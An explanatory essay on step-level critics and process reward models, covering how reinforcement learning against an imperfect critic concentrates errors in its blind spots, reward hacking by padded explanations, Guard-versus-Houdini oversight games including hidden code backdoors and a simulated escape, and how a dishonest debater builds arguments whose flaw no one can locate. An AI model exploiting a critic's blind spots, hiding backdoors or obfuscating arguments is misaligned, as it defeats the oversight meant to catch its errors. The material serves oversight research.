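# Step-level supervision when the reasoning policy outperforms its critic

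## Step-level critics and what it means for a policy to outperform one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train and filter such models by grading their work. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer. Process supervision grades the steps, so a grade shows where a solution went wrong, and the method can work on problems that have no answer key. People cannot read every solution that a training run produces, so a second model usually does the grading. Researchers call the model that writes the reasoning the policy, or generator. The model that grades each step is a step-level critic. (Reinforcement learning also uses "critic" for a network that predicts future reward during training, which is a different device.)

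A critic that outputs a number for each step is a process reward model, or PRM. Other critics write a critique first and base their verdict on it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two designs discriminative and generative, respectively. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built the best-known early PRM, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024). They had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems, then fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict the labels. The model that wrote the solutions was also based on GPT-4, so the critic and the policy started at the same level. Problems arise when the policy keeps improving and the critic does not keep up.

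### A wrong step that passes

Lightman and colleagues printed several wrong solutions that their PRM rated highly. One appears to answer a question from a 2006 American school contest. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? LIVE by Po-Shen Loh solves this in *2006 AMC 10B Problem 17*. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same color, and the bags match exactly when he returns one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.

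The table condenses the flawed route into six steps. The miscount in step 5 appeared in the original, but the wording and scores are illustrative.

| Step | Text | Correct? | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice can move any of 5 balls. | Yes | 0.99 |
| 2 | Bob then has 6 balls to choose from. | Yes | 0.98 |
| 3 | That makes 5 × 6 = 30 equally likely outcomes. | Yes | 0.98 |
| 4 | The bags match if Bob returns the color that Alice moved. | Yes | 0.97 |
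| 5 | There are 5 colors, so 5 outcomes do this. | **No** | 0.93 |
| 6 | The probability is 5/30 = 1/6. | No | 0.95 |

Step 5 is wrong because Bob holds two balls of the matching color and can return either, so ten outcomes qualify. The step sounds right because there are five colors.

The arithmetic in Step 6 is correct but uses a wrong number, and graders differ in how they treat such steps. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad solutions by frontier models, also counts every later step that depends on the mistake as wrong. This difference in convention alone can change a critic's error rate per step.

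### What a step score measures

The 0.93 on step 5 could estimate how likely the step is to be correct, or how likely a solution continuing from this point is to reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for a model that estimates the first and call one that estimates the second a value model. In practice people use "PRM" for both, mostly because of how they get their labels.

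Human labels of correctness are expensive. A cheaper alternative is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes a partial solution several times from a given step and the label is based on how many attempts reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight attempts. A "soft" label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and a "hard" label marks the step correct if at least one does. Both labels depend on the model that finishes the solution. A strong model may correct the miscount in step 5 and reach the answer, which gives a wrong step a good label, while a weak model may fail from a correct step and give it a bad label.

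Another kind of critic scores progress, which *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) defines as the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it. A separate model, the prover, supplies the estimates. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A critic that reports only the chance of success after each step scores the first step higher, even though that step did harm.

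### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce the list of step scores to a single number. For scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ the usual rules are:

- **Last step:** *p*ₙ
- **Minimum:** the smallest *p*ᵢ
- **Product:** *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly penalizes longer solutions. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step. Using only the last step's score would be odd for correctness scores, since a solution can end with a true statement after an earlier mistake. It suits value scores because the final estimate already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying in the earlier estimates would count the same chance of success repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with the last step working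 best for critics trained on Monte Carlo labels and worse for those trained on human labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar result.

The rules can rank the same solutions differently. Suppose a rival solution to the ball problem reaches the correct answer, 1/3, in two steps, with scores of 0.90 and 0.97. The product rule selects it over the flawed solution, 0.87 to 0.81, but the minimum rule selects the flawed one, 0.93 to 0.90. The product rule succeeds here largely because the rival solution is shorter. The geometric mean, which removes the effect of length, also selects the flawed solution, 0.97 to 0.93. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) therefore treats the step scorer and the combining rule as separate components to audit, since either may cause a wrong solution to be selected.

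### Ranking, search and reward

The least risky use of a critic is to rank finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions and the developer keeps the one the critic scores highest. Lightman and colleagues drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The policy never changes, so if the critic misses an error, the only result is one bad answer.

A critic can also guide search before a solution is finished. In beam search, as Setlur and colleagues describe it, the system keeps a small set of partial solutions, samples several possible next steps for each, scores them all, and continues only from the highest-scoring ones. An early mistake that scores well does more damage here, because later steps build on it and the search may already have discarded sounder partial solutions.

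The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the scores change the policy's weights. (Developers also use critics to filter training data, which has some of the same effect.) Much of this work uses group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization train an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares solutions with each other:

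1. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Limits on the size of each update, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, restrain the change.

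Suppose a group has four solutions to the ball problem and the reward is the product score. The flawed solution gets 0.81, the correct one 0.87, and two clumsy attempts get 0.30 and 0.22. The average is 0.55, so after normalization the flawed solution has an advantage of about +0.9. Training then makes every token in that solution more likely, including the miscount. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process-supervised version of GRPO, which normalizes each step's score against all the step scores in the group and credits each token with the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the later ones. This helps if the critic gives a low score to step 5, where the miscount occurs, but if the critic scores that step high, the method rewards the mistake directly.

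### Blind spots, and two ways to count what gets through

Every critic makes some random mistakes, which partly cancel out over many samples. A blind spot is a kind of error that a given critic systematically accepts, such as miscounts that start from a true fact about the number of colors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) makes the same distinction for training rewards, defining systematic error as consistently wrong reward for outputs with a certain property. The distinction matters because a policy can learn to produce outputs with that property. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on noisy verifiers, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

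How much gets through? Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, supply convenient notation. Let *q* be the fraction of the policy's outputs that are wrong, and let β be the fraction of those wrong outputs that the critic accepts. Then:

- **β is the missed share**, or blind-spot concentration: of the errors that remain, how many does the critic accept? The true negative rate, which many benchmarks report, is 1 − β.
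- ***q*β is the accepted-error rate**: of all outputs, how many are errors that the critic accepts?

The missed share, the fraction of wrong answers that the critic accepts, can rise while the accepted-error rate, the fraction of all problems on which the critic accepts a wrong answer, stays the same. If a policy gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and the critic accepts 4 of those answers, the missed share is 10% and the accepted-error rate is 4%. If the policy gets only 10 wrong after some training and the critic still accepts 4, the missed share rises to 40%, but a user who trusts the critic sees as many wrong answers as before. A claim that the critic's blind spots are growing could describe this case or one in which the critic accepts 8 wrong answers after training, but only the second is worse for that user.

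Neither number means much unless we also know how often the critic rejects correct work, since a critic that rejects everything has a β of zero. False rejections do less harm than false acceptances, though, at least when the critic is used to select solutions. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* for best-of-N with a critic that only accepts or rejects. If the critic wrongly rejects some good solutions but never accepts a bad one, accuracy still approaches 100% as N grows. If it accepts some bad solutions but never rejects a good one, accuracy approaches only (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *q*β), which is about 94% for the first policy above.

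Definitions of "wrong" also vary. Rajput and colleagues check the final answer, so they count a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning as correct. The human graders of *Hard2Verify* would fail it. A PRM outputs scores, so β also depends on the threshold chosen for acceptance.

### Three senses of "outperforms"

The easiest sense of "outperform" to measure is size, where the policy has more parameters than the critic. Rajput and colleagues, for example, vary the policy from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters while keeping the verifier fixed. But size only loosely predicts how well a model judges steps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a specialized critic with 7 billion parameters located the first wrong step better than a general model with 72 billion.

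A second meaning is that the policy has a higher solve rate than the critic, so it answers more of the same problems correctly. This is closer to what people have in mind when they worry about superhuman reasoners. However, solve rate measures how well the critic solves problems, while its job is to check the policy's steps.

The most important sense of "outperform" for oversight is that the policy is better at producing convincing errors than the critic is at finding them. This sense is also the easiest to misuse. If a study measures the gap by how many of the policy's errors the critic misses, a wider gap means more missed errors by definition. To test whether a wider gap leads to more missed errors, the study has to first measure how well the critic judges a different set of solutions.

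A weaker solver may be good enough as a checker because checking a solution is often easier than producing one, an advantage known as the generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to two older ones: people recognize things they could not have recalled, and computer scientists distinguish problems whose solutions are easy to find from those whose solutions are merely easy to check. This is partly true of the ball problem. A critic that would not have thought of counting outcomes can still catch the error in step 5 by listing the outcomes for one color and seeing two where the solution counts one.

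Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing can be easier when a question has many right answers. For example, it is easy to produce two graphs that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of edges, but checking whether an arbitrary pair differs can take far more work.

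Step-by-step mathematics offers only limited evidence that a critic can be weaker than the policy it grades. Pandit and colleagues had three frontier models grade their own olympiad solutions, and on most problems each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers need not match the strongest generators. But a critic that approves every step would score exactly the share written correctly, so a higher score shows only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. Each model was also checking its own work, so the result is little evidence of how a weaker critic would grade a stronger policy. The same study found that weak critics approve nearly everything, and that critics' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems. A critic therefore probably needs some solving ability, even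 if it doesn't need to match the policy.

A growing gap between the policy and its critic could raise the missed share, leaving a larger part of the remaining errors in the critic's blind spots. In training, it could also change the speed of exploitation, which is how soon the gold score (a trusted measure of the actual work) stalls or drops while the proxy reward (the critic's score) keeps climbing. It could also change the depth of exploitation, which is how far the gold score eventually falls. Speed and depth need not increase together, since a stronger policy might exploit a blind spot sooner but with a smaller fall in the gold score. The gap might have none of these effects if checking stays so much easier than solving that the critic's weakness as a solver never matters.

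## How optimization moves the remaining errors to where the critic cannot see them

Training against a critic removes the errors it catches and leaves the others, so after enough training most of the remaining errors are ones the critic accepts. This can happen even when the policy is no better than the critic, though a capability gap may speed it up or make it more harmful.

### What training with a penalty for drift converges to

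Most training of this kind balances a high average score from the critic against staying close to the original policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*P*′/*P*) over the solutions that the new policy writes, where *P* and *P*′ are a solution's old and new probabilities. Let λ be the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β, which here already stands for the missed share.) Training then tries to maximize:

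average score − λ × KL(new ‖ old)

The policy that does so is:

*P*′(*y*) = *P*(*y*) × exp(*s*(*y*)/λ) / *Z*

Here *s*(*y*) is the critic's score for solution *y*, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) both use this result. To prove it, call the distribution on the right *P*\*. Rearranging the objective gives λ log *Z* − λ × KL(new ‖ *P*\*). The first term doesn't depend on the new policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is *P*\*.

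Suppose 60% of a policy's solutions are correct, 30% contain errors that the critic catches and 10% contain errors that it misses. The critic scores the caught errors 0 and everything else 1. At λ = 0.25, the formula multiplies the shares of correct solutions and missed errors by exp(1/0.25), or about 54.6, and leaves the share of caught errors unchanged, which gives weights of 32.8, 5.5 and 0.3. After dividing by their sum, 85% of solutions are correct, 14% contain missed errors and under 1% contain caught errors.

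The error rate fell from 40% to 15%, which is a success by most standards, but the missed share rose from 25% to 95% and the accepted-error rate rose from 10% to 14%. Optimization moves probability from caught errors to everything that scores 1, in proportion to its existing probability. One-seventh of the moved probability goes to errors the critic misses.

More generally, training multiplies the odds that a remaining error is one the critic misses by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is how much higher the critic scores missed errors than caught ones. As the penalty weight λ shrinks toward zero, the share of remaining errors that the critic misses approaches 100%.

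### When missed errors outscore correct work

Whether this does harm depends on how the critic scores missed errors relative to correct solutions. In the table, that score varies while the starting policy stays the same. The three middle columns show the percentage of solutions that are correct.

| λ | Missed errors score 0.9 | Missed errors score 1.0 | Missed errors score 1.1 | Missed share, all three cases |
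|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 74% | 73% | 45–50% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 85% | 80% | 92–96% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 86% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 45% | Over 99.9% |

The missed share is almost the same in all three cases, but the results range from excellent to worse than no training, so a high missed share is weak evidence of harm. When missed errors score 1.1, accuracy peaks at about 80% near λ = 0.3 and drops below its starting level near λ = 0.07. Small details can decide which case applies. In the ball problem, the product rule scored the correct solution above the flawed one, while the minimum rule scored it below.

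A critic can look accurate and still have this problem. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a case where the original model writes bad outputs with a small probability ε. A bad output's true value is 1 less than a good one's, but the critic scores it higher by γ. On the model's ordinary outputs, the critic's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)², or about 0.012 if ε is 1% and γ is 0.1. Yet bad outputs become more likely than good ones once 1/λ exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ, which is about 46 here. Labeling a random sample of the model's outputs repairs the critic inefficiently because the sample rarely includes bad ones. When there are many different bad outputs, random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε times as many labels as sampling that anticipates the training.

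When the critic scores missed errors and correct solutions equally, accuracy levels off at 60/(60 + 10), or 86%. The limit is the same as the one Agrawal and colleagues proved for best-of-N, because both methods discard what the critic rejects and keep the rest in proportion. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes systems that return an answer only if several checks all accept it. The errors that survive early checks are disproportionately ones the verifier tends to miss, so each later check helps less. If the verifier always misses a quarter of errors, as in the example, reliability again stops at 86%. Han also calculates a case in which no error is missed every time, half the answers start out correct, and each check catches 70% of errors on average. If the checks erred independently, five of them would leave 0.2% of the accepted answers wrong.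 With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts, 4.7% would be wrong.

Rajput and colleagues conjecture a similar floor for a loop in which a stronger model corrects the rejected answers and the policy trains only on those corrections. The error that reaches users would level off at roughly the initial accepted-error rate, which is 10% in the example. A synthetic simulation supported the conjecture. But when they ran the loop on real language models, it made the policy worse, so they could not test the floor there.

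### Real training can break the tie

The exponential formula describes an ideal endpoint, where training has set the probability of every solution separately, but real updates change parameters that all solutions share. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the same three groups of solutions under gradient ascent, with a verifier that never rejects correct work. An update that favors correct solutions over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more, so equal rewards no longer guarantee a constant ratio of accepted errors to correct solutions. Accepted errors also contribute more to the next update as they become more common, which creates a feedback loop. In one set of simulations, a policy kept improving when 10% of its accepted solutions were initially errors. At 30% it improved and then got worse, and at 50% it got worse throughout.

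Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Correct solutions and accepted errors started out equally common, and the formula predicts that they would stay that way. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup makes this result likely, since copying a hint is easier than applying the rules. Still, it shows that training can favor wrong answers even when the verifier doesn't score them higher than correct ones.

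### How much optimization a critic can support

A developer can limit the damage by stopping early or by keeping λ large. Aouad, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should drift given how much data the critic learned from. In their model, the critic learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, and the policy may drift by a KL divergence of at most *K*. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most:

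σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* passes log(1 + 2*pM*), more drift cannot raise the bound, and doubling the useful drift requires roughly squaring the amount of data. For scale, the worked example at λ = 0.25 uses a *K* of about 0.32. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gains.

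The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. Real critics generalize from their data, and their blind spots often come from generalizing wrongly. The bound also doesn't predict how far the true reward falls after too much training, a decline seen in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues. Most importantly for a capability gap, the formula doesn't include the policy's ability, and all the responses in the experiments came from a single policy, so the result can't establish whether a stronger policy needs a tighter limit.

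### The generation–verification gap, defined

Song and colleagues define the generation–verification gap through the same kind of reweighting. Let *J*(*f*) be the accuracy of a generator *f*, and let *f*[*g*] be the distribution that results from reweighting its solutions by the scores of a verifier *g*. Then:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*)

In the worked example, keeping only accepted solutions raises accuracy from 60% to 85.7%, a gap of 25.7 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement. For a single problem with these numbers, it is 25.7 points out of 40, or about 64%.

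The definition measures how much a particular critic improves a particular policy's output, which differs from the intuition that checking takes less work than solving. The two can come apart:

- **Factual questions:** On trivia, reweighting by a model's own checks changed accuracy by less than one point at every size tested. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either.
- **Sudoku:** Checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in, at least in the formal sense. But on 4 × 4 puzzles only the largest models gained. In one family, a model with 72 billion parameters solved 9% and gained 17 points, while its 7-billion-parameter relative gained nothing.

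When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used larger generators, the accuracy gained by filtering shrank. They attribute this to errors that are harder to detect, but some of the decline comes from larger generators making fewer errors. If a policy errs 10% of the time instead of 40%, and the critic still misses a quarter of the errors, filtering raises accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 26. So a smaller gain doesn't by itself show that the critic missed a larger share of errors.

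The gap also describes the policy's output before training. After training at λ = 0.25, filtering with the same critic adds less than one point, because the policy makes almost no errors that the critic can catch. Song and colleagues similarly found that when models repeatedly trained on solutions they had checked themselves, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds.

Later definitions therefore account for optimization against the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be accurate, inexpensive to run, and robust against a generator trained to exploit it. *Odds Law* (2026) replaces the average rate of false acceptance with the highest rate that any generator of wrong answers could achieve. In the worked example, the average is 25%, but the worst case is 100% because a policy could produce only wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The worst case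 may be too pessimistic, since a real policy might never find most of those errors.

### What changes when the policy is stronger

A stronger policy usually makes fewer of the errors that are easy to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025), for instance, found fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, in the work of stronger generators. Suppose a stronger policy's solutions are 85% correct, 5% caught errors and 10% missed errors. Before any training, the critic misses 67% of this policy's errors, compared with 25% of the original policy's. Yet if the critic scores correct work and missed errors equally, after heavy training about 10.5% of the stronger policy's solutions are errors the critic accepts, compared with 14% for the original.

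Training can reinforce an error only if the policy sometimes writes it, and a stronger policy could make that happen sooner. An error that appears once in a million solutions turns up in about one of every 15,600 groups of 64. If a stronger policy wrote the same error once in a thousand solutions, it would turn up in about one of every 16 groups. In the case Dandapanthula and colleagues describe, that increase would also halve the 1/λ at which the error overtakes correct work.

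The most harmful possibility is that the errors become more convincing. In the table, raising the score of missed errors from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers accuracy from 98% to 45% at λ = 0.05. Even a small gain in plausibility could make training harmful instead of helpful if errors then score higher than correct work.

On the other hand, a stronger policy can more often earn a high score with a correct solution. Suppose that on a hard problem, 1% of a policy's solutions are correct and 10% contain errors the critic misses. If the critic scores both kinds equally, heavy training ends with about 9% of solutions correct. If a better policy solves the problem half the time and still makes missed errors 10% of the time, training with the same critic ends with 83% correct. This advantage shrinks if developers respond by assigning harder problems, on which correct solutions are rare again.

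### A model of oversight based on Elo ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to measure how these effects balance out. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model receives a separate Elo rating for each role, as chess players do. If the ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard wins with probability:

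1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues relate these ratings to general ability, measured by public rankings from Chatbot Arena. This avoids the circularity of defining the capability gap by how much gets past the Guard. They expect each rating to stay flat until a model can play the game, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off when extra ability stops helping.

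In two of the four games, debate before a judge (the Guard) and a simulated AI escape, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis barely changed. In Mafia, where players try to find a hidden traitor, both improved, but Guards improved faster. Houdinis improved faster than Guards only at hiding backdoors in code. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models. This is some evidence against the idea that errors become more convincing with ability, although it concerns deliberate sabotage by models that the researchers prompted to deceive.

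Engels and colleagues also model nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next Guard. For example, a target Houdini might be 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability but only 200 ahead in the game. If both roles gain one game point per point of general ability, a direct check succeeds 24% of the time. A chain of two checks succeeds 58% of the time (76% for each check), and a chain of four succeeds 68% of the time. The chain helps because, with these numbers, a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. When Houdinis have the advantage at equal ability, one direct check appears to work best.

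For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of links, the fitted curves predict success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The Debate rate is little better than chance, since a judge who guesses would win half of the debates.

These estimates assume that the lines stay straight and that the links in a chain fail independently. A more serious problem is that a single Elo rating summarizes a player's performance against every opponent, so it can't represent a policy's learned ability to exploit a flaw in one particular critic. Also, no model in the study trained against a Guard. The results are therefore most informative about what a critic faces before optimization begins.

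### A guarantee for a critic that keeps learning

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study a critic that can correct its own mistakes. In each round, the critic receives a problem and a written solution and names the first faulty step or reports that there is none. An oracle, such as a human expert, then reveals the correct verdict. Naming a step too late is a soundness mistake, because the critic accepted a wrong step, while naming one too early is a completeness mistake. The guarantee covers solutions from any source, including a policy that adapts to the critic's verdicts to find its blind spots.

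The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes. Suppose the critic chooses among a million candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is perfect. If it follows the majority of the rules that fit the evidence so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it can make at most 19 mistakes. A critic that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that at least one remaining rule marks as wrong. In the worst case it makes 999,999 mistakes, all of them false rejections. Allowing one wrong acceptance lowers the worst case to at most 1,413 mistakes in total. Balcan and colleagues define a quantity, the soundness–completeness Littlestone dimension, that gives the best achievable limit for any set of rules and any number of allowed wrong acceptances.

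Such a critic can make a weak policy reliable. A policy with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes a ten-step solution about 0.1% of the time. With a critic, the system can retry each step until the critic accepts it, and give up after too many failures. The chance of returning a wrong solution then depends on how often the critic accepts wrong steps, while rejecting correct steps mostly makes the system give up more often.

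The critic must learn from the solutions that its own verdicts lead to. Balcan and colleagues prove that training it on records of a perfect critic at work may not be enough. In their construction, the policy is likely to make a certain error only after the critic has wrongly rejected a correct step. A perfect critic never rejects a correct step, so the records almost never contain the error.

Several assumptions look doubtful when the policy outperforms the critic. One is that some candidate rule is perfect. If no setting of the critic's weights judges a certain kind of step correctly, the critic can repeat that mistake forever, and a capability gap makes this more likely. Another is that the oracle can find the first error in whatever the policy writes. A complete list of correct solutions can replace the oracle, but only for problems with few correct solutions. Each step must also be checkable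 given the earlier ones, which rules out arguments whose flaw no one can locate. Finally, the policy must have a reasonable chance of writing a correct next step.

The guarantee for the combined system also assumes that the policy's weights stay fixed. The policy can respond to feedback while it works on a problem, but further training could change which errors it makes. The limit on total mistakes would still hold if the oracle kept supplying labels, but the error rate estimated before that training might not.

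*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) avoids assumptions about the policy or the critic but requires more expert checks. Its system sends solutions with uncertain scores to a strong verifier, spot-checks the others at random, and adjusts its thresholds to keep the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts unchecked near a chosen target. As errors concentrate where the critic misses them, the system has to check more solutions. In the worked example, if the target is 10% and the system may not reject correct work, it would have to check 42% of solutions before training and 89% afterward, because correct solutions and missed errors have the same score.

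### Which errors a policy can reach

Once we know how often the policy writes an error and how the critic scores it, we can use theory to predict what happens to that error, but not which errors a real policy will learn to make. The critic's average accuracy doesn't predict them well either.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show this with a task where they can compute an explanation's true quality exactly. A model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and an algorithm determines which features of the request mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers. One rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The verifier's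 score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision, so its scores didn't reflect the quality of the explanation. This less accurate verifier did less damage, with a final true score of 0.71, because nearly every answer received full marks from the start, which left 137 of the 150 training steps with nothing to reinforce. The size of the damage varied across replications, and the task is narrow, so these numbers may not carry over to mathematical reasoning.

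Developers can't find the accepted errors by studying the training record alone if it contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove that such a record looks the same whether the accepted solutions are right or wrong. Independent labels can help. In their digit task, auditing a quarter of accepted answers and training against the errors found brought final accuracy to 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without audits. Labels were easy to obtain for this task because a program could compute the right answer.

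## Arguments whose flaw no one can locate

Auditing and retraining can repair a critic only if someone can tell which steps are wrong. Sometimes nobody can, even when everyone involved knows the conclusion is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

OpenAI researchers came across this problem while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. In these studies, people played every role. The debaters argued about physics problems, and the judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. Each debater supported an answer with subclaims. The debate then moved to one of the subclaims, and this process repeated until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle.

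The researchers could counter several of the tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let opponents question the debater's teammate, who had not seen the later debate. But the researchers found no remedy for long arguments that contained a fatal error with no sign of where it was.

### How to build one

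A debater can make such an argument without knowing where its error is. To defend a false answer, the debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends both assertions in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Someone defending a false statement F picks any statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. They can then split each claim the same way, using a new statement with a 50% chance of being true, and still only one of the resulting claims is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and anyone who can't tell whether the chosen statements are true can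 only give each claim a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

An honest critic may know that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to object to any step. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A fast test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that both claims look equally plausible. A critic who could reliably tell which claim is false, at this split and every later one, could factor the number.

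Barnes and Christiano admit that this example is artificial, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that replace an easy question with hard ones. In physics, the dishonest arguments looked more like honest ones. Experts often know an answer through concepts and experience that have little to do with the steps of an opponent's argument. For example, a physicist can be sure that a perpetual-motion machine won't work even if they don't know which of fifty claims about its gears is false.

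A critic that cannot locate a flaw can still claim that one of the steps is wrong, but a dishonest critic can make the same claim about a correct proof. A judge who checks a few steps will find no errors in a correct argument and will almost never find one in a flawed argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail.

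### Why this is not a blind spot

Training can correct a critic's blind spot if someone with better judgment labels examples of the error. But in an obfuscated argument, a critic that gives every step a 99% chance of being right may be perfectly calibrated, because 1 in 100 such steps is wrong. More training on step labels doesn't help if nobody can supply them. Comparing the solution with a known final answer would show that it failed, but not which step was wrong.

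This problem can arise even when the critic is as capable as the policy, because neither can find the error. If a stronger policy can locate its own error and the critic can't, the error is an ordinary hidden one that a better critic could find.

Step-level critics have one advantage over a debate judge because they read every step. Obfuscation can defeat them only when they can't tell from reading a step whether it is correct. A critic can catch the miscount in the ball problem by listing the outcomes. But the one-line claim "This number has no prime factor between these two values" could take longer to check than anyone can wait.

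### One hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a solution has 100 steps and a critic gives each one a 99% chance of being right. The minimum rule scores the solution 0.99. The product rule scores it 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is the chance that every step is right if errors are independent. If they aren't, the true chance could be almost anything:

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
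|---|---|
| One misunderstanding, 1% likely, would ruin every step | 99% |
| Steps come in ten blocks of ten, and each block is right or wrong as a whole | 90% |
| Errors are independent | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and it could be any of them | 0% |

The step scores are the same in every row, so no rule for combining them can distinguish the rows. The minimum rule gives the obfuscated argument in the last row a score of 0.99 although it is certainly wrong, and training on that score does not teach the policy to avoid it.

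A critic could instead score each step by its chance of being right if all the earlier ones are. The product of these scores is the exact chance that the whole solution is right, however the errors are related. In the last row, the scores would be 99/100, then 98/99, and so on down to 1/2 and finally 0, so their product is 0. Barnes and Christiano adopted a similar rule for debaters who knew that two claims couldn't both be true. However, the critic can give these scores only if it already knows that the argument contains an error. If used as step-level rewards, the scores would also penalize the last few steps most, wherever the error was.

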